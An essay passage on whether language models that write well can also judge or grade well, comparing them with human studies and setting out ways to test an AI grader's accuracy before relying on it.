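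One model can be better than another at recognising the right answer but worse at producing it. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and Qwen2.5 72B, a larger modern model, were both tested on supplying missing words and sentences. A version of Talkie trained to follow instructions gave the authentic answer the highest probability 37.4% of the time, against 10.8% for Qwen. When the models wrote their own answers, however, Talkie scored 6.3 and Qwen 19.1. Some of the difference may come from how well each followed instructions. Still, a researcher who chose between them by their written answers would have chosen the model whose probabilities fitted the period worse.

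The human studies found nobody who performed well but couldn't recognise good work at their own level. That leaves open whether good performance requires such judgement or whether the two merely develop together in people. A machine that writes well but judges badly would show psychologists that not every system needs good judgement to produce good work, though it wouldn't show how people produce it.

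The best reply to West and colleagues is that they did not test people on their own writing, so they may have compared models with an idealised person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also warns against this bias. If people's abilities to write well and to recognise good writing are less closely linked than West and colleagues supposed, models may be less unusual than they seem.

The 2026 results also count against the idea of a fixed difference, with people judging better than they generate and models doing the opposite. Reasoning models that can usually reject their own weak answers look more like people in this respect. But people still aren't a safe guide to machines, because if the relation between the two abilities can change this much between generations of models, an analogy that fits one model may not fit the next.

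### May a model that writes well also grade?

Someone who has to decide whether to let a good writer grade gets different advice from each of these positions.

West and colleagues' advice implies that she shouldn't count the model's writing as evidence that it can grade. They recommend regularly comparing models with people, so she could have the model and some experienced human graders mark the same answers. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument implies that passing an exam in the subject isn't enough either, because the model may know the definitions and still misapply them. Vafa and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on a few impressive verdicts, especially if a wrong grade would have serious consequences.

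Millière and Rathkopf's argument is most useful when a model grades badly. Before rejecting the model, a teacher should give it the marking scheme, examples and time that a human grader would get. If it then grades well, she can use it under those conditions, even if it reaches its verdicts in a way no teacher would.

Lake and colleagues don't discuss grading, but their example of Go suggests another way to test a grader's understanding. A grader who understands the subject should be able to adapt when the marking scheme changes, for instance if an essay now has to argue the opposite case. A model that keeps rewarding the old answers has probably learned what good answers usually look like rather than what makes them good.

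All of this advice involves testing the grading itself. *Chronologic* did this before using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark simple answers as pass or fail. It tested Claude on pairs of answers of known quality, and used pass-or-fail marking only for questions where Claude usually succeeded. On average, Claude wrongly passed or wrongly failed fewer than 5% of answers. The paper also says that a different judge would need to be tested before grading models from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

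A smaller check can follow the same plan. If a model rejects all 60 of 60 answers known to be wrong, it probably accepts fewer than 5% of such answers, because a grader that accepted 5% would have only about a 5% chance of rejecting all 60. The wrong answers should include the kinds of subtle mistakes that will come up in use. The check also needs a separate set of right answers, since a model that rejects everything would otherwise pass.
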